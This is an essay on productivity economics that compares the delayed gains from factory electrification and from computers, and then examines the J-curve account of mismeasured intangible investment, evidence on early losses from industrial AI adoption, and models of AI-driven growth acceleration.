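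David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, adds an arithmetical reason to expect late gains. A simple version goes like this. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of production by a fraction g, and firms use it for a share s of output. Average cost is then 1 − g × s times its old level, which gives:

TFP growth = g × (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − g × s)

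New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the share of output made with the new method rises fastest when it reaches 50%. TFP growth peaks slightly later, because the inputs needed per unit of output keep falling, so a given saving is a larger percentage of what remains. If the method cuts inputs per unit by 20%, TFP growth peaks when firms use it for about 53% of output.

This is a good reason not to expect the biggest gains at the start, but it can't explain a jump like the one after 1919. On the same curve, TFP growth would already reach about 70% of its peak when firms used the new method for a quarter of output. The explanation for the late surge therefore works only if unit drive was rare before the war, and nobody counted how many factories used it. Devine's inference that it was rare is reasonable but rests on indirect evidence. Engineers were still defending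 group drive in 1926, toolmakers had been slow to build machines for individual motors, and the average motor kept getting smaller, as it would if firms were switching from driving groups of machines to driving single ones.

### Why factories waited

According to David and Wright, the main obstacle was that old factories still worked. An owner had to compare the running costs of the existing plant with the full cost of a new one. Suppose an old mill makes a batch of cloth for $80 in wages, materials and fuel. A new mill could make it for $70, plus $15 to cover interest and wear on the new building and machines. If both kinds of mill cost the same to build, a firm with no mill would build the new kind. A firm that owned an old mill would keep it, because $80 is less than $85. Many such owners connected motors to the shafts they had, and one shoe factory in Maine ran that way until 1962. When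 investment boomed in the 1920s, many more firms were building from scratch.

Cheap power also came late. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for nearly two thirds of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919, power companies supplied the electricity for 57% of it. Steam turbines had made large power stations much more efficient, and alternating current could carry their output over long distances. Regulation of the power companies had also largely moved from town governments to the states, which made it easier to finance regional networks. By David's figures, the real price of electricity fell by 1.3% a year in 1892–1902, by 6.8% a year in 1902–12 and by 10% a year in 1912–20.

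Power was a small part of factories' costs, but its price still held back electrification, probably mainly because firms without cheap power to buy needed their own power plants. Small firms often could not afford one, and power companies gave them electricity for the first time. By buying power, a larger firm could leave the engines and boilers out of a new factory.

Toolmakers and manufacturers then had to work out how to use the motors. In 1901 toolmakers still generally built machines for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range for motors. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple but ran at one speed, which made them unsuitable for many jobs until manufacturers adopted more specialised machines that needed less variation in speed. Installing unit drive did not automatically raise a firm's productivity. In 1905 the power company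 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers the motors and do the engineering for free, in effect supplying expertise they lacked. Even in 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it hard to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

David and Wright consider wages as important as any of these factors. In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants a year arrived from Europe. The war cut off this immigration, and Congress then kept it low. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. These changes suited the new factories, where one unreliable worker could disrupt a whole line and running the machines took more individual judgement.

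If that is right, the timing of the surge was partly accidental. The war made labour scarce, which gave firms a reason to reorganise. David and Wright suspect that it also held back investment in the 1910s, so that firms made many delayed improvements at once in the 1920s.

### How much did electricity contribute?

The best evidence for David's account is that TFP growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguishes growth that occurs across industries at once, which he compares to yeast, from growth that appears in scattered places, which he compares to mushrooms. David and Wright find that growth in the 1920s was of the first kind, as one would expect from a technology that nearly every factory used. They also find that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, and that this relationship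 strengthened over the decade.

Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, assembled records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, where earlier researchers had only aggregate data. Factories that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. This makes it hard to argue that motors contributed nothing to the gains, though we can't determine from factories in one state how much of the national surge motors explain.

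David reports that the spread of "secondary" motors, by which he means motors that drove tools on the factory floor, was strongly associated with the surge across industries. He treats these motors as a stand-in for unit drive. In Devine's tables, however, a secondary motor is one that ran on electricity the factory generated itself, however many machines it drove. If David's data follow the same definition, they are a poor measure of unit drive, especially in the 1920s, when most new motors ran on purchased power.

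Crocker's reports allow a rough check on the size of the effect. If every factory in the country had switched to unit drive during the 1920s and gained 30%, TFP growth would have been about 2.7 percentage points a year higher, roughly half of the actual acceleration. This may overstate the effect, since not every factory switched and firms that were pleased with their motors were probably more likely to report results. But Crocker described gains within the same floor space, so his figures leave out much of what a new building could add. Electricity could plausibly have caused a large part of the surge, but motors alone can't easily account for all of it.

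David and Wright attribute the surge to the new factories and the new labour market together. They treat Henry Ford's assembly line, machinery for moving materials, and continuous chemical processing, which all spread in the same years, as part of electrification, though they concede that much of the materials-handling machinery did not require electricity. Classing these changes separately would give electricity less of the credit. Devine discusses another possible cause, the rise of large firms run by professional managers, which the business historian Alfred Chandler stressed. In the early 1920s Ford cut the time it took to turn ore in the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4, partly by taking control of mines, shipping and railways. Electric motors helped inside the factory, but a good deal of the improvement happened outside it.

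Other countries had the same technology but got different results. In Britain, manufacturing TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% in 1924–37, and capital per unit of output fell in every industry group. This resembles the American pattern, but the acceleration was only about a quarter as large. Wages don't obviously explain the difference, since real labour costs in manufacturing rose by about 4.5% a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more experience coping with high wages, and that American high schools produced workers who could easily learn new routines. In Japan, one set of estimates shows manufacturing TFP growth doubling in the 1920s and then falling back, much as in the United States, but an older set shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years on either side.

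Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, offer the most serious challenge to the American numbers. They estimated TFP for 38 industries between 1899 and 1941 to replace John Kendrick's figures, on which David and Wright rely. They find that TFP grew more slowly than Kendrick thought, and that its growth was spread across many industries and varied a great deal over time. They conclude that Gordon's great inventions, including electricity, were important but less so than he claimed. In the 2017 version of the paper, they reject the idea that four such inventions caused most of the growth.

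Their finding that growth was broadly based weakens David's best evidence without refuting it. A technology that everyone adopts will raise productivity in most industries, but so will many unrelated improvements happening at the same time. The correlation between electrification and capital productivity is therefore more informative than breadth alone, because unrelated improvements would be unlikely to be concentrated in the industries that electrified most.

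Bakker and colleagues also reject the claim, pressed hardest by Alexander Field, that TFP grew faster in the 1930s than in any other decade of the century. If Field is right, factory electrification explains less of the century's TFP growth, since motors already supplied 78% of factory drive by 1929. Long-run figures from David and Moses Abramovitz also make the 1920s look less exceptional for the economy as a whole. After adjusting for changes in the quality of labour and capital, they estimate that TFP grew about 1.4% a year both from 1890 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1966. The surge transformed manufacturing but did not lastingly raise the growth rate of the whole economy.

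### How long was the lag?

People who cite this history often say that electricity took forty years to pay off. The figure depends on the starting date, and on whether one counts to the beginning or the end of the surge in productivity growth. By coincidence, electric motors came to provide more than half of the power driving factory machinery at about the time that TFP growth took off, so 1919 can serve as the date for both events.

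| Starting point | Years to 1919 | Years to 1929 |
|---|---|---|
| Edison's first central power stations, 1881 | 38 | 48 |
| First motor in a factory, about 1883 | 36 | 46 |
| Alternating-current motors go on sale, 1892 | 27 | 37 |
| Main components of regional power networks in place, about 1903 | 16 | 26 |

The forty-year figure is the time from the first commercial product to a large effect on productivity. For measuring how long firms took to respond once the technology was good enough, 1903 is a better starting point, and the delay is closer to fifteen or twenty-five years. Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower, so it would be unfair to blame factory owners for not reorganising around them.

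The speed of adoption is also hard to compare. The economist Jack Triplett objected that computer prices were falling much too fast for electricity to be a useful guide. David replied that electricity prices had also fallen quickly once the technology matured, and that the pace of adoption depended mostly on how hard it was to change everything else in the factory. This seems a fair answer. He also claimed that the share of factory power from secondary motors grew by 26.2% a year in 1899–1914, and that computers' share of the services of business equipment later grew at nearly the same rate. But Devine's tables show the horsepower of secondary motors growing by only about 20% a year over that period, and their share must have grown more slowly still, because total factory power was growing too. David did warn in the same paper that close statistical resemblances between the two episodes were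 probably coincidences.

The lag was also shorter in countries that electrified later. Britain set up its Central Electricity Board only in 1926 and built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan had switched to electric power more completely than America by 1930. American firms had spent decades learning what motors were good for and waiting for their old mills to wear out. British and Japanese firms could copy the finished design, and many small Japanese workshops went straight from hand looms to electric ones, with no steam plant to replace.

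## The computer paradox and how it ended

Paul David wrote about dynamos to explain a puzzle about computers. American firms had bought more and more computing power since the 1970s, yet productivity had grown much more slowly after 1973 than before. Robert Solow (1987) described the puzzle in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a book review in the New York Times: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in ..." He was criticising two authors who believed that programmable machines had revolutionised manufacturing but saw no need to show that productivity had responded. He pointed out that the slowdown had come everywhere, "including Japan", so it was hard to blame American managers alone for using the machines badly.

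The paradox ended with the revival in American productivity growth of about 1995–2004. The episode is good evidence that a technology's gains can arrive late, but not that they last.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation was that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, tested this with growth accounting. Between 1970 and 1992 the stock of computer equipment, adjusted for improvements in quality, grew by 27.6% a year. But it earned only about 0.6% of business income, so its contribution to output growth was:

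0.006 × 27.6% a year ≈ 0.16 percentage points a year

The slowdown of the early 1970s was about 1.5 percentage points. Computers would have had to earn more than 5% of income to offset it at that growth rate, about nine times their actual share. Their share stayed small because computer prices fell by 11% to 19% a year, so firms got far more computing power without spending much more of their money on it. In 1993 computers made up only 2% of the value of business equipment and buildings.

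Nobody observes what computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel had to estimate it. They assumed that computers earned the same net return as other capital, 12.3% a year, plus 24.3% to cover their rapid loss of value, for a gross return of 36.6%. Then they tried more generous assumptions. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had found a gross return of 81% in a study of 367 large firms, but using that figure raised computers' contribution to growth to only 0.35 percentage points. The contribution was about 0.32 points if statisticians missed a dollar of computer output for every dollar they counted, and about 0.4 points if software and computer staff were added to the original estimate.

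Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, objected that this answers a different question, because Solow was probably talking about TFP, which excludes what computers contribute as an input. The objection is fair, but the generous assumptions partly answer it. Any return on computers above the normal rate would appear in TFP, and even the 81% return implies an excess of only about 0.2 points a year. The contribution from computers was therefore too small to have reversed the slowdown. This does not explain the slowdown itself, which the economist Zvi Griliches called "a problem, but not a computer problem".

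Griliches put more weight on mismeasurement. More than 70% of private investment in computers went to trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hardest to measure. Triplett gives the example of cash machines. Each withdrawal cost a bank about half as much as one handled by a teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals, so the bank saved little. The main gain was convenience, which did not count as output because banks usually didn't charge for it.

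Triplett concluded that mismeasurement of output probably hid some of the benefit of computers but was too small to resolve the paradox. He notes that the slowdown was abrupt, while any worsening of the statistics would have been gradual. If mismeasurement were the explanation, TFP growth should also look worst where firms use many computers and output is hard to measure. Kevin Stiroh found that TFP growth fell in service industries as they installed more computers, but he found the same in the stone, clay and glass industry, where output is not known to be especially hard to measure.

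A third group of economists thought that firms had wasted much of the money. Triplett cites a newspaper report that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion, and he notes that some successful projects, such as faster share trading, mostly moved profits from one firm to another. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's estimate of an 81% return is evidence against general waste, but the firm-level studies of the time did not settle the question. The estimate's margin of error ran from about 40% to 120%, several earlier studies had found poor returns, and a high return to one firm can come at a rival's expense.

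David argued that the gains were still to come. Triplett doubted this because firms computerise their most valuable tasks first and extend computing to less valuable ones as it gets cheaper, so later uses should add less than earlier ones. His argument assumes that each use of a computer is separate from the others, but a firm may gain little from any one use and a great deal once it has enough of them to change how it works.

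Triplett published his paper in May 1998. The revival was by then more than two years old.

### What made productivity grow faster

Economists missed the start of the revival partly because the early data were wrong. In *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) compared successive official estimates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour productivity growth for 1996 at 0.8% in early 1997, 1.9% a year later and 2.7% by 2007. The Congressional Budget Office also raised its ten-year forecast of labour productivity growth, from about 1.2% a year in January 1997 to 2.7% four years later.

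Information technology (computers, software and communications equipment) can raise labour productivity through three channels. Its makers can become more efficient, which raises TFP in their industries. Other firms can buy more of it for each hour worked, which is capital deepening. Those firms may also find better ways of working with it, which would raise TFP outside the technology industries.

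Economists use prices to estimate TFP growth among computer and chip makers. If chip prices fall quickly while chipmakers' wages and other costs do not, the chipmakers must be getting more output from their inputs, or they would go out of business. Economists then weight each industry's TFP growth by its sales relative to total business output, so a small industry can matter if it improves fast enough. By Robert Gordon's figures, computer makers accounted for about 1.5% of business output in the late 1990s, and their output per hour rose by 35% a year. Multiplying the two gives half a percentage point of labour productivity growth for the business sector, up from about 0.2 points before 1995.

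*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) gives the fullest breakdown. The first row below shows average annual growth in per cent, and the others show contributions in percentage points. The last row combines other capital, labour quality, and corrections for utilisation and for the disruption of installing equipment.

| Source of growth | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
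|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 1.56 | 3.06 | 1.56 |
| TFP in making information technology | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Capital deepening from using it | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| TFP in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Everything else | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.86 |

Producing and using information technology each account for about a quarter of the acceleration in labor productivity growth after 1995. Faster TFP growth in the rest of business accounts for almost all of the remaining half. Only about a third of the acceleration in TFP itself came from information technology producers. These shares are approximate because narrower profit margins at chipmakers caused part of the fall in chip prices, and the method counts that part as greater efficiency.

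Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attributed about two thirds of the revival's initial acceleration to the use of information technology and the production of computers. Six years earlier, they had predicted that computers would probably not increase growth much because their share of the capital stock would stay small. Hardware's share of income did stay small, rising by their estimate only from about 1.4% to 1.65%. But firms began adding to their stock of hardware roughly twice as fast, so hardware's contribution to output growth rose from 0.25 to about 0.6 percentage points.

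Jorgenson and colleagues attribute almost 80% of the acceleration in labour productivity in 1995–2000 to information technology. Investment in information technology slumped after the dot-com crash of 2000, but labour productivity grew even faster over the next few years. Comparing 2000–05 with the slow years before 1995, they attribute only 24% of the faster growth to information technology.

The later gains came mostly from TFP in the rest of business, and economists disagree about what caused them. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that the industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to raise labour productivity most in the following years. This suggests firms were cutting costs under pressure, which they could not do indefinitely. Other economists attributed the gains to a delayed benefit from the computers of the 1990s. Susanto Basu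 and John Fernald found some evidence for this in a link between TFP growth and earlier growth in computer capital. Oliner and colleagues, however, found that industries' productivity gains were linked to their information technology in the 1990s but not after 2000. I think both probably played a part, but TFP is a residual, so we can't use it to tell how large each was.

Gordon at first gave computers much less credit. In 1999 he argued that the whole improvement in the underlying trend had occurred in computer manufacturing, and that the rest of the speedup was a temporary effect of the boom. His view became harder to defend when productivity growth stayed high through the 2001 recession.

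### The firms that reorganised

If firms gained from computers by changing how they worked, the gains should have grown over time. In *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt used data on about 600 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Firms that added computers raised their output even from one year to the next. In the version published in 2003, the gains over five to seven years were up to five times as large as those over one year. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to slower investments that firms made alongside the computers, particularly in reorganisation.

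In 2002, Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that computers were more productive in firms that had also reorganised their workplaces, typically by giving employees more say over their work. But firms chose whether to reorganise, and well-managed firms may simply be more likely both to reorganise and to use computers well. This objection is weaker against the study of gains over time, which compares changes within firms and so removes any lasting advantage a firm had from the start.

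Oliner and colleagues give the examples of Walmart's supply chain and Dell's practice of building each computer to order. Such changes cost money, and they cite an estimate that American firms spent about $1 trillion a year in 2000–03 on intangible capital that the national accounts left out, nearly as much as all the business investment that the accounts included. When they added the intangible capital that goes with information technology to their growth accounting, productivity growth came out higher than the official figures in 1995–2000 and lower afterwards.

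These findings support David's claim that the explanations for the paradox are compatible. He argued that mismeasurement, disappointed expectations and slow learning are all to be expected while an economy adapts to a general-purpose technology. A firm that is still reorganising pays for something that statisticians do not count, and it has so far gained little from its computers.

### Why the revival ended

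After 2004 all three contributions from the table fell back to their earlier levels or slightly below. The largest drop was in TFP outside the technology industries, from 0.90 points a year to 0.06. Few people expected the slowdown. In February 2007 Jorgenson and colleagues forecast that labour productivity would grow about 2.5% a year over the next decade. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, put growth in 2005–16 at 1.3% a year. Growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries for which they had OECD data, so a purely American cause is unlikely.

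A general-purpose technology can succeed and still produce this pattern, a level effect. Businesses could buy computers from the early 1950s, and the productivity revival began about four decades later, so computers took about as long as electricity to make a large difference. The revival came within ten years of Solow's remark in 1987, so the remark was not proof that computers would never raise productivity. But the faster growth of the late 1990s did not last, and growth from AI could also slow later, even if its gains turn out to be large.

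Gordon reads the ending roughly as the close of a computer revolution that had mostly run its course. Byrne and colleagues disagreed, arguing that chips were still improving quickly and that official price indexes did not reflect this. They projected labour productivity growth of about 1.8% a year, with 2.5% possible if faster progress in chips spurred innovation elsewhere. Chips kept improving, but productivity growth stayed low for the rest of the decade, which suggests that better chips were not enough without new and valuable ways to use them.

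Brad DeLong blames the financial crisis instead. In *Potential Output and Total Factor Productivity since 2000* (2014), he points out that in Fernald's own data potential output grew by 3.2% a year from early 2003 to the end of 2007, and by only 1.45% a year afterwards. But potential output also depends on the growth of labour and capital, and his first period includes nearly two years of the revival. Since TFP growth had slowed before the crisis, the crisis can only have prolonged the weakness.

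The most hopeful reading is that the revival was the first of two. *Will history repeat itself?* (Syverson, 2013) shows that labour productivity growth also slowed partway through electrification, at about the same stage as in 2004–12, and then sped up again. This is only one precedent, and the second acceleration came when electric motors already drove most factory machinery, so something else may have caused it. The slowdown after 2004 has also lasted much longer than the one Syverson compares it with. TFP was still growing slowly when the pandemic began in 2020, and if growth speeds up now, it will be hard to attribute that to the computers of the 1990s.

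## Why measured productivity can lag behind the technology

When a firm pays to reorganise its work around a new technology, national accounts mostly don't record what it gains. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) show in *The Productivity J-Curve* that this omission makes TFP growth look too slow at first and too fast later. The pattern is called a J-curve because measured productivity dips below its true level and then rises above it.

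The J-curve is a claim about productivity statistics. People often confuse it with the claim that the gains themselves arrive late because a technology is of little use until people have invented other things to go with it. Both would explain disappointing early figures, but only the J-curve implies that the economy is doing better than the figures show.

### Two errors of opposite sign

If a company takes a team off its usual work for a year to put up an office building, statisticians count the building as investment, and so as output. If the team instead redesigns the organisation to make good use of AI, the example in Syverson's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, its hours still count as an input but the new organisation does not count as output, so measured TFP falls.

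Later the company produces more with the same staff and equipment. Its new organisation contributes to output, as a machine would, but is not counted as an input. Measured TFP therefore includes that contribution and rises too fast.

To correct for both errors, we need two extra terms in the growth-accounting equation:

true TFP growth ≈ measured TFP growth + (N ÷ Y) × growth of N − (R ÷ Y) × growth of U

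Y is output as statisticians measure it, and N is the year's uncounted investment. U is the stock of intangible capital that firms have built from such investment, and R is the income this stock earns. The term with N adds the missing output, and the term with U subtracts the contribution of the missing input. The approximation is good as long as N and R are small compared with Y.

A hypothetical firm has 100 people and no machines, and each person makes one unit of output a year. For three years, the firm moves 5% of its hours to redesigning its work. Each year of redesign reduces that year's output by 5 units and builds an asset worth 5 units, which adds 1 unit to output in every later year and never wears out.

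| Year | Hours spent on redesign | Counted output | Value of asset built that year | Yearly services of earlier redesign | Measured TFP | True TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 5% | 96 | 5 | 1 | 96 | 100 |
| 3 | 5% | 97 | 5 | 2 | 97 | 100 |
| 4 | 0% | 103 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 100 |
| 5 | 0% | 103 | 0 | 3 | 103 | 100 |

Measured TFP is counted output divided by 100 people's work. True TFP includes the asset in both output and inputs. In year 2, the firm makes 96 units and an asset worth 5, for a total output of 101. Its inputs also total 101, with 100 from people's work and 1 from the services of the previous year's redesign.

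True TFP stays constant because the firm gave up 15 units of output over three years to gain 3 a year afterwards, much as if it had bought a machine. If AI also made the staff 1% more productive every year without the firm giving up any output, both TFP columns would grow about 1% a year faster.

Growth is understated only in year 1. In years 2 and 3 the firm still spends 5% of its hours on redesign, yet measured TFP is already growing by 1% a year while true TFP stands still. This is because the term (N ÷ Y) × growth of N in the equation is the year's rise in N as a share of output. Heavy uncounted investment keeps the measured level of TFP too low, but it makes growth look too slow only while that investment is still increasing. In a whole economy the increase can last a long time, because firms start at different dates.

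### Inferring the missing investment from share prices

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the stock market to estimate investment that nobody records. A firm's shares and debt should be worth about as much as everything the firm owns, including assets that its accountants ignore. If firms with an extra $1 of software are typically worth $3 more than firms with the same other recorded assets, investors are presumably paying the additional $2 for things that come with the software, such as trained staff and better processes. Applying that ratio to software investment in the national accounts gives an estimate of uncounted investment for the whole economy.

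"The Productivity J-Curve" estimates how measured TFP changes when the uncounted intangible capital that accompanies research spending, software and computer hardware is included. National accounts already treat all three as investment, but they leave out the training and reorganisation that go with them. For research, the correction to TFP growth is small because firms have invested in it steadily for decades. When intangible investment and the stock of intangible capital grow at similar rates, the errors from leaving them out nearly cancel. The correction is largest for software and smaller for hardware. Counting the intangible capital that goes with hardware and software makes the level of American TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure at the end of 2017.

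The gap accumulated over a long period, so correcting for it would offset only part of the productivity slowdown. In the working-paper version, whose combined estimate also covers research, the gap was already 11.3% at the end of 2004. It grew to 15.9% over the next thirteen years, which implies that official TFP growth was too low by about 0.3 percentage points a year. TFP growth fell by 1.3 points after the revival, so the correction would recover less than a quarter of the fall even if the official figures for the revival were right. Those figures were probably too low as well, which would make the recovered share smaller still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had concluded earlier that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the slowdown.

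The gap was also still widening in 2017, more than sixty years after businesses could first buy computers. In these combined estimates, official figures had not yet begun to overstate growth. The American data therefore support the downward part of the J much more strongly than the upward part.

These estimates value hidden assets at what investors would pay for them, not at what firms spent to build them. If investors would pay much more than firms spent, either a dollar spent on reorganisation builds something worth several dollars, or share prices reflect something besides productive assets.

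There are good reasons to doubt the evidence from share prices. Well-managed firms may buy more software and also be worth more for other reasons. Firms can also become more valuable by taking business from rivals, which adds nothing to national output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues noted in 2019 that two of the most profitable uses of AI until then, targeting online advertisements and automated trading, largely worked this way.

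An investment boom makes the problem worse. If enthusiasm raises the market value that goes with $1 of software from $3 to $4, the estimate of hidden assets rises from $2 to $3, so overpricing by a third inflates the estimate by half. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but firms surely did not lose three quarters of their knowledge of how to use computers. An average over several booms and slumps can still give a rough idea of how much capital the accounts leave out. Today's share prices are a poor guide to AI, particularly because high valuations for companies that sell AI are weak evidence of how much redesign their customers have done.

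### When the gains really are late

Better statistics would remove the J-curve but not the real delay before a technology becomes useful. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1994) models this delay. In the model, a new general-purpose technology does little for the economy until enough complementary inputs exist, meaning products and methods designed to work with it.

Suppose the old technology yields 100 units per worker, and the new one yields 12 for each complementary invention. With eight inventions the new technology yields 96, so firms keep the old one. The ninth raises the yield to 108, and firms switch. Each later invention adds 12 units to measured output per worker, while the first eight didn't raise it at all, although they were just as necessary. Output may even fall before firms switch, because people developing the inventions are not producing goods.

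Growth in the model therefore comes in cycles. Output and productivity stagnate or decline in the first phase of each cycle and grow quickly in the second, until a better general-purpose technology starts the next cycle. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) extends this to an economy in which industries adopt the technology one after another. Each adoption sets off a smaller cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. If AI follows this course, software firms could be well into their gains while hospitals have hardly begun to reorganise, a difference that the national average would not show.

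Productivity gains can also take longer to appear than they need to. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, argue that when the makers and users of a technology deal with each other only through ordinary market sales, both will innovate "too little, too late". Each side's inventions are worth more if the other side also invents, but neither gets paid for the benefit it brings to the other, and neither can easily forecast what the other will do. American toolmakers were in this position around 1900, when few factories were ready for machines with individual motors. A simpler cause of delay, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention, is that firms need time to install enough of any new technology to affect the whole economy.

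The two explanations partly overlap. If national accounts counted the development of complementary inventions as investment, part of the early dip in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model would disappear from the statistics, but consumers would still have to wait for the extra goods.

### Early losses in American factories

A national average can't show whether the firms that adopt a technology are the ones whose productivity dips. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in manufacturing firms, using two surveys they helped the Census Bureau design. The surveys predate ChatGPT and cover AI such as machine vision and systems that predict equipment failure. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

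Plants that used more AI in 2021 were more productive, but they were also larger and had more equipment. After McElheran and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for differences in management, a plant with one standard deviation more AI use had TFP 1.3% lower than otherwise similar plants. The researchers also compared about 55,000 firms with their own past. Between 2012 and 2017, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in what a firm produced from given inputs.

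Between 2017 and 2021, firms that had used more AI in 2017 grew faster. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8%, sales by 0.5% and sales per worker by 0.3%. This fits the J-curve, but the 0.3% productivity gain offsets only about a sixth of the earlier 2% loss (the two measures differ slightly). The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021, and McElheran and colleagues concede that these figures are probably somewhat too favourable. The researchers could not establish whether or when the average adopter made a net gain.

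Young firms gained more from using AI. The estimates imply that, over the four years, one standard deviation more AI use raised growth in sales per worker by about 2% at a brand-new firm, but by only 0.3% at a 25-year-old firm.

The study's most striking estimate, a 44% loss of TFP, needs careful interpretation. To test whether AI caused the losses, McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers complained of a lack of AI expertise with plants whose managers did not. The plants without this complaint used slightly more AI, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI caused that whole difference, a full standard deviation more AI would cut output per worker by over half and TFP by 44%. This calculation multiplies the original gap by about twelve, so it would also multiply any small effect that expertise had on productivity by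 another route. In workshops that make one-off orders, managers' expertise did not lead to more AI use and was not associated with significantly lower productivity, which is some evidence that expertise did not affect productivity by another route. Even so, the 44% applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, about 3% of the sample.

McElheran and colleagues attribute most of the early loss to real disruption and a smaller part to uncounted investment. Plants that adopted AI accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff. Older plants also dropped useful routines, such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures, and this could explain about half of their TFP loss. These results come from the same comparison of managers' answers, so the direction of the effects is more credible than their size.

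An earlier version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* claimed "causal evidence" of the J-curve. The December 2025 draft describes its estimates as part of a "collage of evidence", a more modest claim that seems right. The study makes it hard to believe that early adopters gained immediately, and it supports a real delay in gains better than it supports the accounting errors that gave the J-curve its name.

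### What would count against a lag

Syverson warns that persistently slow measured growth, even with wide adoption of AI, would not prove that AI is having no effect. He adds that measured growth may have understated actual growth for well over a decade with earlier technologies. A sceptic can fairly object that supporters of such a theory can explain away any disappointing figure by saying that the gains are still on the way.

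The J-curve equation limits how much growth can go unmeasured. For measured TFP growth to understate true growth by one percentage point a year, firms' uncounted investment has to rise each year by an amount equal to about 1% of output. After ten years, firms would be devoting an extra 10% of output to training and redesign. They would need to spend even more, because their earlier investments would by then be raising measured growth. The J-curve can therefore plausibly explain a gap of a few tenths of a point for a long time, or a full point for a few years, but not a full point for a generation.

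Investment on that scale would also appear in payrolls, training budgets and consultants' fees, even though national accounts treat these as running costs. If surveys found that firms were buying AI but spending little time or money reorganising around it, the J-curve could not explain weak productivity figures.

The theory also requires the investment to pay off eventually. Once firms stop increasing it, measured TFP should grow faster than true TFP. If this never happens, the redesign was not worth what it cost, and the low early figures were roughly right because measured output had not left out a valuable asset. The theory would also be weakened if, after several years, the firms that reorganised most thoroughly did no better than similar firms that bought the same software but did not reorganise.

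A real delay in productivity gains is harder to test for because Helpman and Trajtenberg's model does not specify how many years the first phase should last. It does imply that firms with access to the complementary inventions should gain before others do. If those inventions became common and the firms using them still showed no benefit, the need for more of them would be a weak explanation for the missing gains.

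Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that optimism about AI could turn out to be false hope, and that optimists would have to change their minds if productivity growth never recovered. That condition has no deadline, so Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon on productivity growth in the 2020s is a better test, although a J-curve lasting more than a decade could outlast the bet.

Optimists should be equally careful when measured TFP rises, because it can jump just because firms have finished reorganising and their staff have returned to ordinary work. In the example, measured TFP rose by 6% in the year the firm stopped redesigning, while true TFP did not change.

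## The view that growth could keep accelerating: Trammell and Korinek on automated production

Acemoglu estimates how much AI will save on work people already do, and David considers how long firms take to reorganise. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek ask what would happen if machines could do nearly all work, including building more machines. They conclude that growth would probably be much faster, and that in many cases the growth rate would keep rising.

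Trammell and Korinek have written two rather different papers titled *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. The first (Trammell and Korinek 2020, updated in 2023) surveyed economists' models and sorted the possible effects of AI on growth into four kinds. AI could lower the growth rate, or raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution did. It could make growth speed up without limit, which they called a Type I growth explosion. Or it could make growth speed up so quickly that output would become infinite at a finite date, which they called a Type II explosion and now call hyperbolic growth.

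They add that physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. They do take seriously a path that resembles one of these curves "for some time", until land, energy or something else runs short. Even a temporary acceleration could matter a great deal, since an economy that grew by 30% a year for only 20 years would end up 190 times as large. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI's own progress, where super-exponential growth is a transition from a slow exponential to a faster one. A curve fitted to the transition could predict well for years without showing when it would end.

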